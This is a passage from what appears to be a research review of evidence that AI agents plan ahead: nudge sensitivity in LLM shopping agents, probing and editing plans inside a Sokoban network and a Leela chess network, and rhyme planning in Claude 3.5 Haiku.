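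Ye then added an instruction to reuse whichever tool had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's average score rose from 0.14 to 0.86, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. The other two models barely improved. The first two could therefore adapt much better than they did by default. But a high score wouldn't show lookahead, because the instruction is a simple rule about past success and failure. An agent can follow it without predicting anything.

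### Defaults, suggestions and star ratings

Models' choices can also depend heavily on how the options are presented. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, used a game in which players choose between baskets of prizes. The contents are hidden, and players spend points to reveal them. In some games, the program offered one basket as a default. People ended up with that basket 88% of the time, compared with 51% when it wasn't the default. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-Mini took the default every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro took it about 90% of the time, close to the rate for people.

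Taking the default was a good strategy, because it was the basket with the most prizes and accepting it saved the cost of looking. The models earned about as much as people did, so suggestions are a better test. At the start of some games, the program recommended a randomly chosen basket and revealed how many prizes it held of its most common kind. People took the suggestion 37% of the time, and the models between 62% and 99%. Every model earned less than people did, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had matched people without a suggestion. When the suggestion came after the player had already chosen, two of the models accepted it less often than people did.

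*AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026) reports that newer reasoning models sometimes come closer to human sensitivity to nudges, but use a lot of computation to do so.

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports less uniform results from a more realistic experiment, in which 17 models and 30 people chose between the same pairs of products in an online shop. A label such as "best seller" or an expert recommendation raised people's chance of choosing a product by 9.9 percentage points. The effect was smaller for nine of the models. Customer ratings had a much stronger effect on most models. A higher rating raised o4 Mini's chance of choosing a product by 81 points, compared with 5 for people. When both products had the same rating and price, labels had a much larger effect, which for GPT-5 grew from 13 points to 53.

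The models also responded strongly to what the user wanted. When the prompt described a user who didn't trust experts, the effect of expert recommendations almost disappeared. If the models had a fixed reaction to the label, the effect would have remained. They seem to have used ratings, prices and labels as evidence about what to buy when they had little other information, though they gave that evidence far more weight than people did.

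More reasoning does not always make an agent less dependent on such cues. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested 3,600 agents, running on six models, in a simulated grocery store. Each agent chose between two products in each of six categories. Without any cue, it would pick the target product half the time. Agents kept a preselected product 92% of the time with reasoning switched off and 86% of the time with high reasoning effort. But when the shop marked a product as having the highest customer satisfaction, reasoning raised the share of agents that chose it from 96% to 98%.

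The averages combine very different results. Reasoning reduced Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of defaults from 84% to 48%, which is about chance, but raised GPT-5.4-mini's acceptance of the satisfaction label from 91% to 99%. A preselected box provides little information about a product, whereas customer satisfaction is a reason to buy it, so an agent that thinks about consequences might well ignore the first and follow the second. These results don't show whether the models reasoned this way.

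### The answers may already be in the training text

Unlike a rat in a devaluation experiment, a language model may have read a great deal about the experiment it is taking part in. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) argue in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that a model can produce an expected result by extrapolating from descriptions of it in the training text. They propose a test in which models from other developers read the same input and predict the result. If the predictions are right, the experiment can't show whether the result came from the process researchers are looking for or from continuing familiar text.

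In one study, GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after it read relaxation exercises. Three models from other developers later predicted the direction and size of both changes for a person reading the same texts. Their predictions don't prove that GPT-4 lacked an anxiety-like state, since a model with such a state might give the same answers.

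Schulz and Scheuber cite GPT-3's two-step result as a sign of planning, but their objection applies to it too. The task had been in the literature for years, along with explanations of what a model-based player does after a rare flight. Binz and Schulz generated new sequences of flights, so GPT-3 couldn't have memorized the answers to each round, but it could still have learned the general pattern. They also found that GPT-3's answers to other famous problems could depend on the wording. For example, it solved a classic four-card logic puzzle but failed when they listed the same cards in a different order. They acknowledge that presenting the two-step task differently might have changed its behavior on that task too.

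The objection is weaker for the rigid choices in the reversal game, because text about how people behave would predict faster switching than the models showed. But training on text could still produce rigidity by teaching models to repeat themselves. Binz and Schulz noticed that GPT-3 tended to repeat options it had already seen, and they suspect this comes partly from learning to predict words, since a phrase that has just appeared is likely to appear again. A long list of past choices could lead to the same kind of repetition. DeepSeek-V3.2 repeated its choice about 96% of the time after a loss, which looks more like repetition than a response to reward. Gemini-3 and GPT-5.2 switched noticeably more often after losses than after wins, so repetition alone can't explain their choices.

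### Many ways to pass a simple test

Even if a model had never read about the two-step task, it could produce the lookahead pattern by following a simple rule. If the last planet visited had treasure, the model picks the ship named after that planet, and if it had junk, the model picks the other ship. After a rare flight to Y, for example, it picks ship Y if it found treasure and ship X if it found junk. This rule gives the lookahead answer in all four rows of the table without estimating the 70/30 odds or comparing the values of the two ships.

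Schulz and Scheuber make the same general point about devaluation tasks, which are simple enough for an agent to solve in many ways. They conclude that behavior alone "constrains little". Behavior can still rule out some explanations. GPT-3's choices don't fit a controller that repeats whichever ship came before a reward, and the shopping agents' choices don't fit a fixed response to a label. Behavior can also be enough to predict what an agent will do in similar conditions. For example, a company that sends a shopping agent to a website needs to know that the agent will probably accept the default, whatever computation produces that choice.

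To find out which computation produced a choice, researchers must intervene inside the network. Schulz and Scheuber suggest rewarding one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy for a long time, then giving both a devaluation test. If an agent keeps working for the devalued outcome, researchers would silence the pathway that links the cue directly to the response. If the agent then stops, a strong habit had been overriding its knowledge of the outcome. If it continues, weak goal-directed control is the more likely explanation. Researchers can distinguish these cases only if they can find separate pathways in the network for habit and goal-directed choice.

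## A Sokoban player that learned to plan without being built to

Researchers have already intervened in this way on a much smaller network, which plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets in a walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so some mistakes are permanent. For example, a box in a corner is stuck, because the player would have to stand inside the wall to push it out. A box on the nearest target may also block the only way to another target, which makes the level unsolvable long before the player gets stuck.

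Skill at Sokoban doesn't prove that an agent looks ahead, because a neural network can extend cached responses to new positions. An agent couldn't master the game by storing a separate value for every position. Even on an empty 8-by-8 grid, four boxes and a player can be arranged in about 38 million ways, and every new level has its own walls and targets.

Devaluation tests are less useful here too. They rely on the rat remembering a change that it can't see at the lever, but a Sokoban agent sees the whole board at every step. If an experimenter adds a wall, the agent sees a different board, and a good cached response might still work there.

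### Better play with time to think

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained the original network by trial and error. It earned 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing a level, lost 1 for pushing a box off a target, and paid a small cost for every step. Training adjusted the network's weights in proportion to

(g − v) ∇ log π(a|h)

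Here π(a|h) is the probability the network gave to action *a* after the observations *h*, *g* is the total reward that followed, and *v* is the total the network had predicted. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the weights that would make the action more likely. Actions that lead to more reward than predicted therefore become more probable. The rule doesn't include a prediction of where a box will go, and the network had no built-in search procedure.

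The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its working memory, the hidden state, is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. Each update combines a square's numbers with those of its neighbors. The most studied version has three layers and runs through all of them three times, or three ticks, before each move. The hidden state carries over between moves, so the network can continue a computation while the agent is walking.

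After a billion training steps, the DRC agent solved 99% of new levels. I2A, an agent built around simulating future moves, solved 84% in the same setup. When Guez and colleagues gave the DRC agent extra time by making it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a similar network with 1.29 million parameters and found that six such thinking steps gave a 4.7% gain. The agent could solve some levels only with this extra time. Without it, the agent tended to push the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the rest of the solution.

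The agent also often walked in a circle before touching a box, even though every step lowered its score. Giving it six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When the team retrained the network with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty, it replaced many of its circles with standing still. The agent therefore seems to circle to gain time to compute.

It is less clear what the agent computes in that time. When the research group FAR AI described this work in a forum post, *Pacing outside the box*, a reader asked whether the network might just be analyzing the current board more thoroughly, as a deeper network would, without looking ahead.

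### Reading the plan out of the network

Bush and colleagues addressed this question by looking for separate evidence of each part of their definition of planning: forming plans, evaluating them and acting on them.

To find out whether the agent forms plans, the team used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. For every square on the board, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each answer could be up, down, left, right or never. Because the correct answers depend on what the agent does later, the team let it play 3,000 levels to the end and then labeled each earlier moment with what the agent went on to do.

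For each possible answer *k*, the probe computes a score:

score(k) = w(k) · g

Here *g* is the list of 32 numbers that one layer holds for the square, and w(k) is a list of 32 weights that the probe learns. The probe picks the answer with the highest score. With only 160 weights in total, it can't do much planning of its own. The team also trained probes on the board itself, and these did far worse. So the network must already have worked out much of what it was going to do.

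The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form paths from boxes to targets. Early in a level, these paths often make up a full solution, although some arrows are missing or wrong. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a similar probe could predict box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy on hard levels.

The arrows appear gradually. Some paths grow forward from a box, one or more squares per tick, while others grow backward from a target until the two meet. Computer scientists call this bidirectional search. The network can also extend several paths at once because it updates every square in parallel.

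The evidence that the network evaluates plans comes from cases where it changes them. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a short corridor, which would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box and its target. Within a few ticks, the arrows had moved to a longer route that left the corridor open. In other levels, the network first sent two boxes to the same target and then redirected one of them. It also formed new plans when walls appeared or disappeared during play.

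The researchers designed the levels in these examples by hand, and a changed plan doesn't directly show why it changed. Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for five steps in 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The decoded plan matched the agent's later behavior better as the ticks went by. During training, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could decode its plans well. Both results suggest that the agent uses the extra time to improve its plan, which partly answers the reader's objection.

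### Writing in a different plan

A network could represent its future moves without using that representation to choose them. To test whether the plan affects behavior, Bush and colleagues changed it. They took the weights that a probe had learned for an answer and added them to the network's numbers for a square:

g ← g + w(k)

This pushes the network towards representing that answer for that square. The team built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. They added the weights for "never" to squares along the short route, and the weights for one direction to a single square at the start of the long route. The network had to work out the rest of the long route itself.

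Some levels offered two routes for the agent to walk, and others offered two routes for a box. The team made 200 levels of each kind by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the longer route. For comparison, the team repeated the interventions with random weights of similar size.

| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
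|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between sets. Disturbing the short route may sometimes be enough to send the agent the other way. But the probe weights worked much more often at every layer, so the agent's behavior depends on the plan that the probes detect.

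Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test at the same time as Bush's group. They tried to change a single move at each of about 24,000 moments from difficult standard levels, using a more precise method of editing the activations. Changing the planned direction of a box worked 49.3% of the time on average. Many of the failures involved pushes that would have made the level unsolvable, such as pushing a box against a wall it would later have to leave. When the team tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the rate rose to 82.5%.

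Edits to the agent's planned path worked much less often, 7.1% on average and 20.7% by the more generous measure. The plan for the boxes seems to come first, and the agent's path is fitted around it. When the researchers stopped forcing a bad plan on the network, it usually found a better one and followed it.

### How a path grows

Probes show what a plan contains, but not how the network builds it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced much of that process through the network's weights. The hidden state consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square of the board. The paper identifies 59 of these as path channels, which store planned movements. If a channel for pushing right is strongly active at a square, the agent will later push a box on that square to the right.

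When the team erased the information the path channels had carried over from earlier computation, the agent's solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Directly editing the box channels changed the agent's action as intended 86.3% of the time, slightly more often than editing through the earlier box probe.

The paths grow through what the team calls plan-extension kernels. A kernel is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every square to combine it with its neighbors. Leaving out some details, a kernel for pushing right works like this:

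R(x+1) ← R(x+1) + w R(x)

R(x) is the activation of the "push right" channel at column *x*, and *w* is a positive weight. If the network plans to push a box right from column 3, the box will arrive in column 4, so the kernel raises the activation for pushing it right from there. The kernel therefore contains a small part of a model of the game, even though nobody gave the network one. Backward kernels work in reverse from the targets. The kernels that add turns are weaker, so paths tend to run straight until something stops them.

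Walls produce negative activations, and the same kernels pass these back along a path. Suppose the activation for pushing right is 0.8 on the last open square and −1 on the wall beyond it. With a weight of 0.5, the backward kernel adds half of the −1 to the 0.8, lowering it to 0.3. As this repeats, the activations along the path weaken, and another path can replace it. In one large level, the researchers switched the negative activation at a wall to positive, and the network then planned a route through the wall. This is stronger evidence that the network evaluates its plans than watching them change, because the researchers changed the plan by altering the predicted obstacle.

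### How one route wins

When a box can go in more than one direction from the same square, the channels for those directions suppress one another until only the most strongly activated one remains active, a process known as winner-takes-all. In a level with two equally good routes, the route with slightly stronger activation won within two steps. When the team removed the connections between the two directions' channels, both routes stayed active.

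The strength of a path's activation therefore partly serves as a value. It rises along routes that connect to a target, falls along routes that meet an obstacle, and determines which route the agent takes. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a separate record of how good each plan was but did not find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not generate several plans and then pick the one with the highest predicted value. The later work suggests they found no separate record because the evaluation is part of the path's activation.

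But activation strength is not an estimate of future reward. The agent loses 0.1 points per step in this version of the game, so a correct estimate would be lower for a longer route. The activations don't include this penalty. The network usually picks the shorter route only because paths grow at a limited speed and the shorter one tends to connect first.

Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by giving the network two partly drawn routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both routes were two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer one, even though the extra pushes would lower its score by about 0.6 points. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one was two squares short, the network chose the shorter one.

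The agent still meets this report's definition of lookahead control, because it predicts where pushes would take the boxes and rejects routes that don't work. It mostly evaluates whether a route connects a box to a target, and much less how many points the route would earn.

### How far the result reaches

The Sokoban agent is a clear case of model-free training producing lookahead, and the finding isn't limited to one training run. Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels, extension kernels and winner-takes-all connections in four more networks they trained from different random starting points.

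Other designs show some of the same signs of planning. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) applied the probes to recurrent Sokoban networks that make only one pass through their layers per move. A four-layer network had a more complete plan at first, but a two-layer network caught up over the next few moves and played almost as well. This fits the idea that a network can spread its planning over several moves, though the team read the plans without trying to change them. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrence and in a DRC agent that plays a simplified Pac-Man.

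In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave the trained Sokoban agent to a group of AI research agents and asked whether it formed internal plans, without telling them what Bush's group had found. On average, the research agents recovered 75.8% of the original findings. They were better at finding the representations than at using them to change the Sokoban agent's behavior, and they missed the bidirectional search. This is only a partial replication, because Chung also worked on the original study and the language models may have been trained on text about it.

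All of these agents play on small grids where they can see everything and each action has a predictable result. The DRC network's hidden state also has the same layout as the board, so researchers knew where to look for a plan and what it might look like. They would have no such layout to guide them when studying an agent whose plans concern conversations or computer files. Even in Sokoban, parts of the computation remain unexplained. Moving the agent's starting position by one square can change which route it picks without making the choice any better, and Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet say how the network decides when to switch from one box to another.

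### A planner whose goal is still untested

None of these researchers has tested whether the Sokoban agent learned a wrong goal, as Langosco's group tested its agent by moving the coin. Bush and colleagues infer from the Sokoban agent's plans that it searches for routes between boxes and targets. It forms such plans even in levels with five or six boxes, and in levels with no agent to carry them out. But the designers also wanted boxes on targets, so these levels can't distinguish the intended goal from a proxy.

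Finding the network's goal was nevertheless one of the reasons for the work. In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues write that they want to be able to tell whether a network is an optimizer and "what its true goal is". They call the Sokoban network a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself pursues a goal by internal optimization, and describe what they found inside it as "sort of a value function".

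The closest the researchers came to finding a wrong goal was the agent choosing the longer of two routes, which shows that its internal evaluation differs from the reward it trained on. They regard this difference as benign. The agent still pushes the box to a target, and it chose the longer route only after the researchers wrote two half-finished routes into its hidden state.

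## A chess network that finds the right move and plays another

When researchers changed the Sokoban agent's plan, its moves usually changed too. But a larger network, which plays chess, does not always act on its plan. In thousands of positions, its middle layers favor the winning move, yet it plays a different one.

### Compressing a search into one forward pass

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search. The network's policy gives each legal move a probability, and its value estimate gives the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. At each position in its tree, the search follows the move with the highest score:

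score(a) = Q(s,a) + c P(s,a) √(total visits) / (1 + N(s,a))

P is the policy's probability for the move, N is how many times the search has visited it, and Q is the average value of the positions it led to. The number *c* sets how much the policy counts. Suppose a quiet move has a probability of 0.6, 90 visits and an average value of 0.1, while a sacrifice has a probability of 0.1, 9 visits and an average value of 0.8. With *c* at 2, the quiet move scores 0.23 and the sacrifice 1.00, so the search visits the sacrifice next. A good move can therefore get most of the visits even if the policy gave it a low probability.

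Leela's developers train its policy network to predict how a search divides its visits among moves. If 930 of 1,000 visits went to one move, the network's target for that move is 93%. This training is model-based because the search uses the rules of chess to work out where moves lead. But the policy network can also play without search, picking each move in a single forward pass. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) put the strength of such networks at up to human master level.

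The network may play so well without searching because training compressed some of the search into it, so that it works out future moves within the forward pass. Or it may have learned which moves a search tends to favor when a position looks a certain way. That would be cached control, even though the training examples came from lookahead. As in Sokoban, the network can't simply have memorized positions. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) calls memorization futile in chess even at large scale.

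### Traces of moves still to come

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) presented the first evidence that the network looks ahead. They used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's policy network solved and a weaker version didn't, each with a single winning move and a known best line of play after it. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black captures it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move.

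The network holds a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the team looked for signs of the third move in the numbers for the square where the piece would land. They used a causal intervention called activation patching. They ran the network on a slightly altered board, copied its activations for one square into a run on the original board, and measured how far the odds of the correct move fell. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Among squares with no obvious role in the puzzle, the largest effect on each board averaged 0.55.

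Jenner and colleagues also found how this information could reach the first move. Attention heads are the parts of the network that carry information between squares, and one of them, L12H12, often carries it from the third move's landing square to the first move's. When the researchers set this one connection to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

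Finally, they trained a probe that compares the activations of two squares. Starting from the first move's landing square, it gives every other square *y* a score:

score(y) = (U h(y)) · (V h(first))

Here h is the list of activations for a square, and U and V are grids of weights that the probe learns. The probe predicted the network's move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

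These experiments covered one line of play per puzzle, in positions chosen to be hard to solve by simple rules. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves. The probe was less accurate for moves further ahead, and its accuracy for the seventh move was low but still better than on a random network.

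Cruz also studied 609 positions where the network was split about evenly between two good moves. Patching the third move's landing square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as expected if it were comparing them. But L12H12 mattered much more in some kinds of puzzle than in others, particularly when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved. Cruz acknowledges that the results can't settle whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. No one has explained the chess network's lookahead in as much detail as the Sokoban agent's planning.

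### Reading a move from every layer

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) asked what happens to the right move after the network finds it. The network has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and normally chooses a move only after the last one. To read a move from an earlier layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the steps that rescale the activations, and fed the result into the network's usual policy output. This technique, called the logit lens, has no trained parts of its own, so it can't learn to solve the puzzles itself, as a powerful probe might.

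The moves read from each layer were good enough to enter in a tournament. On the Elo scale, which chess players use to rate strength, play improved from 609 after layer 0 to 1,117 after layer 11, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. But some puzzles that an earlier layer had solved were no longer solved at the end. The team calls these forgotten puzzles. In one, the player can force checkmate by giving up the queen on f1:

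| Read from | Queen captures on f1 (wins) | Queen retreats to c8 (loses) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 0.02% |
| Layer 8 | 51.8% | 0.02% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 0.07% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Final output | 5.8% | 37.0% |

The winning move already has a probability of 46% after layer 0, probably because the early layers favor captures of all kinds. A high probability for the right move at an intermediate layer therefore doesn't prove that the network looked ahead.

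Sandmann and colleagues used filters like those of Jenner's team and found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They also required the network to give over 50% probability to each of the player's later moves in the winning line, once the earlier moves had been played. So the network can finish these combinations once the first move has been played for it. Forgotten puzzles also turned up in several other Leela networks of different sizes.

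### The lookahead still works

In the forgotten puzzles, lookahead still supported the winning move, but not strongly enough for the network to play it. The team repeated the earlier experiments on these puzzles and found similar patterns. The third move's landing square was again unusually important, and a probe could decode that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In the example above, cutting L12H12's connection between the two landing squares lowered the probability of the queen capture from 5.8% to 1.0%.

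Many of the solutions, though perhaps not all, depended on lookahead. The team tested this on 2,068 forgotten puzzles where patching had detected lookahead and the correct move was still ranked first after layer 13. Cutting the L12H12 connection displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when the team cut all the head's other connections. Cutting the matching connection in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%. These are lower bounds on how many solutions depended on lookahead, since the information can take other routes.

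The network's value estimate also favors the right move. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the estimated chance of winning is higher after the correct move than after the move the network plays. But someone has to make each move on the board and run the network again to get this comparison, so it doesn't show that the network rated the position as winning when it chose its move. At the puzzle position itself, the estimated chance of winning averages only 21.6%, and it rises to 75.6% after the correct move.

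The low first estimate is roughly right for a player who will probably miss the win. The value of a position should equal the average value of the positions that follow, weighted by how likely the player is to choose each one:

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) V(s after a)

For the forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side gives a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the network's direct estimate. The value estimate and the policy therefore agree, and neither reflects the win until after the first move.

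### A late shift toward safe moves

The solutions to forgotten puzzles tend to look dangerous. 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and most begin with a check or capture. In 68.3% of cases, the network plays a quiet move instead.

To see whether this reflects a general preference for safety, Sandmann and colleagues borrowed measures of king safety and threats from an older chess engine, Stockfish 8. For each layer, they calculated how much its choice of moves would change such a measure on average:

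average change = Σ π(a) × (change caused by a)

Suppose a layer gives a 70% probability to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that worsens it by 30. The average change is 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30, or +5. Across 10,000 positions from ordinary games between engines, the early and middle layers tended to favor moves that attack the opponent. The late layers increasingly favored moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

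The team then changed this preference directly. They calculated which direction in the network's activations would make it care more about the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the other way:

h ← h + α |h| v

Here *v* is the direction, |h| is the typical size of the activations in that layer, and α is the strength of the push. With α at −0.5 in layer 13, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. With the same change on a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. Random directions helped much less.

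This is good evidence that a preference for safety causes many of the failures. It is less clear that steering only lets through a solution the network had already found but suppressed, because the steered network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Steering at layer 2, an early layer, supports the team's explanation more directly. The middle layers treated the correct move much as before, and about three quarters of that move's gain came in the final layer.

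*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar example in a newer Leela network. In one position, the player can checkmate in one move, but the network assigns that move a probability of only 28.8% and slightly favors a pawn capture. Removing a single feature that detects the player's own pawn in front of the king raised the checkmate's probability to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gave too much weight to defense, although they traced this effect in only one position.

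A single network can therefore look ahead and also apply a general preference that overrides the result. The preference resembles cached control, since it favors a kind of move that usually works, even in positions where that move loses. But no one has traced how the final layer computes the preference, so it could also involve some lookahead.

Finding a planning mechanism in a network isn't enough to predict what the network will do. Researchers also need to know what else affects its choice, and how strongly. Jenner's team showed that lookahead influences the chess network's output, and it still does in the forgotten puzzles, but there it doesn't decide the move. And a bad move doesn't show that the network was unable to find a good one.

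### Caution that usually pays

The override may not be a fault, because most chess positions contain no winning sacrifice, and a player who gives up the queen whenever it looks promising will lose a lot of games. Puzzles are a biased sample because people select them for their surprising solutions.

There is good evidence that the late layers help in ordinary play. The full network is about 600 Elo points stronger than the version read from layer 13, so it would score about 97% against that version. But this comparison removes everything the final layer does, including computation unrelated to safety. A training experiment by Miłosz and colleagues on the strongest released Leela network gives more direct evidence. Further training on puzzles alone made the network better at tactics but about 260 Elo points weaker, so the original would score about 82% against it.

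However, a preference that is sensible on average can still be a mistake in a particular position. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles to see which moves it would have trained the network to play. On average, the search put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have been trained to play the solution rather than a more cautious move. The network probably learned caution from more ordinary positions and extended it to these.

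The full engine corrects most of these mistakes, because its search tries the winning move and sees what follows. The team measured how often it played the solution after evaluating different numbers of positions, using the policy from either the final layer or layer 13:

| Positions evaluated | Forgotten puzzles, final layer | Forgotten puzzles, layer 13 | Solved puzzles, final layer | Solved puzzles, layer 13 |
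|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% | 100% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 99.98% | 98.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 100% | 99.99% |

The 0% and 100% in the first row follow from how the team chose the puzzles. Because of the final layer, forgotten puzzles need more search to solve, while the layer's advantage on the other puzzles almost disappears after a short search. When the network plays without search, nothing corrects the final layer when it overrides the right move.

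Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve how the network plays without search by training it on the results of games against itself. They penalized it for abandoning moves that the original network had rated highly. After about 2,000 training steps, its accuracy on puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and it played at least as well as before. The original network had ranked the solution second in 71% of the puzzles it got wrong, and the training mostly fixed near misses like these. It recovered no solution that the original network had given a probability below about 5%. Some of the missed wins could therefore be avoided without weakening the network overall, but most remained.

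## Planning ahead for a word inside a language model

A language model writes one token at a time, but the right token can depend on a word that comes later. For example, to end a line of verse on a particular rhyme, a writer has to choose earlier words that make the rhyme make sense. A model could pick the rhyme first and choose the earlier words to fit it, or it could improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at the end. Readers can't tell from the finished couplet which method the model used.

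Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked it for a second line to make a rhyming couplet. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The model had candidates for the last word of the second line before it wrote any of that line, although the team had expected it to improvise. To trace the computation, the team trained a second network to reproduce the model's activations from features, each of which responds to a recognizable concept such as a word or a sound. At the end of the first line, features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit". These rhyme features were active on the newline token, which comes just before the second line.

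### What the interventions changed

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features on the newline token, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The words before the rhyme also changed, because in the original line the "rabbit" features had activated features for comparisons, which led the model to write "like a".

The team could also insert a plan by activating a feature for "green", taken from another poem, on the newline token. The model then ended its line with "green", even though this didn't rhyme. Activating the feature at any other token they tried had no effect. When they inserted "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, "Illuminating the peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

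Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

The finding also holds in a much larger model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Claude Opus 4.6 to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. For the same carrot line, the description of the newline token mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt the activation from the edited description, and pushed the model in the direction of the resulting change. This worked about half the time. Some of the new lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse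 in a house of a cat", so the edit did not always produce a coherent plan.

### Why decoding a future word is not enough

Many earlier studies trained probes to predict later words from a model's activations, and some treated success as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that this sets the bar too low. They require two things of an internal representation before they count it as latent planning:

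- **Forward planning:** it causes the model to write a particular word or concept later on.
- **Backward planning:** it also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for that word.

In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas". Erasing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin", which would meet the first condition. But the model would probably write "is" whatever the capital was, so the second condition would fail.

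A probe can succeed even when neither condition holds. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe trained on the activations at 6 can predict 12, although the model only has to add two each time.

Hanna and Ameisen showed the problem by repeating an earlier probing experiment. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. In Llama-3 8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted fairly well which of four common animals the model would choose. The researchers then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the output switched to the other prompt's animal less than 10% of the time, and usually the animal didn't change at all. The choice may have depended on earlier tokens, which the swap left alone. But the models' sentences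 also did little to prepare for a particular animal. For example, the words "small, curious" before "fox" would have suited a mouse just as well.

The same doubt applies to *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (Yan, Zhu and Sanborn, 2026). Yan and colleagues asked two models to list 60 guesses at people's heights. The longer the list grew, the better the activations predicted a number eight tokens ahead. They interpret this as planning that strengthens as the model's own text accumulates. But they didn't intervene on the activations, and a list that had settled into a regular pattern would give the same result.

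### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

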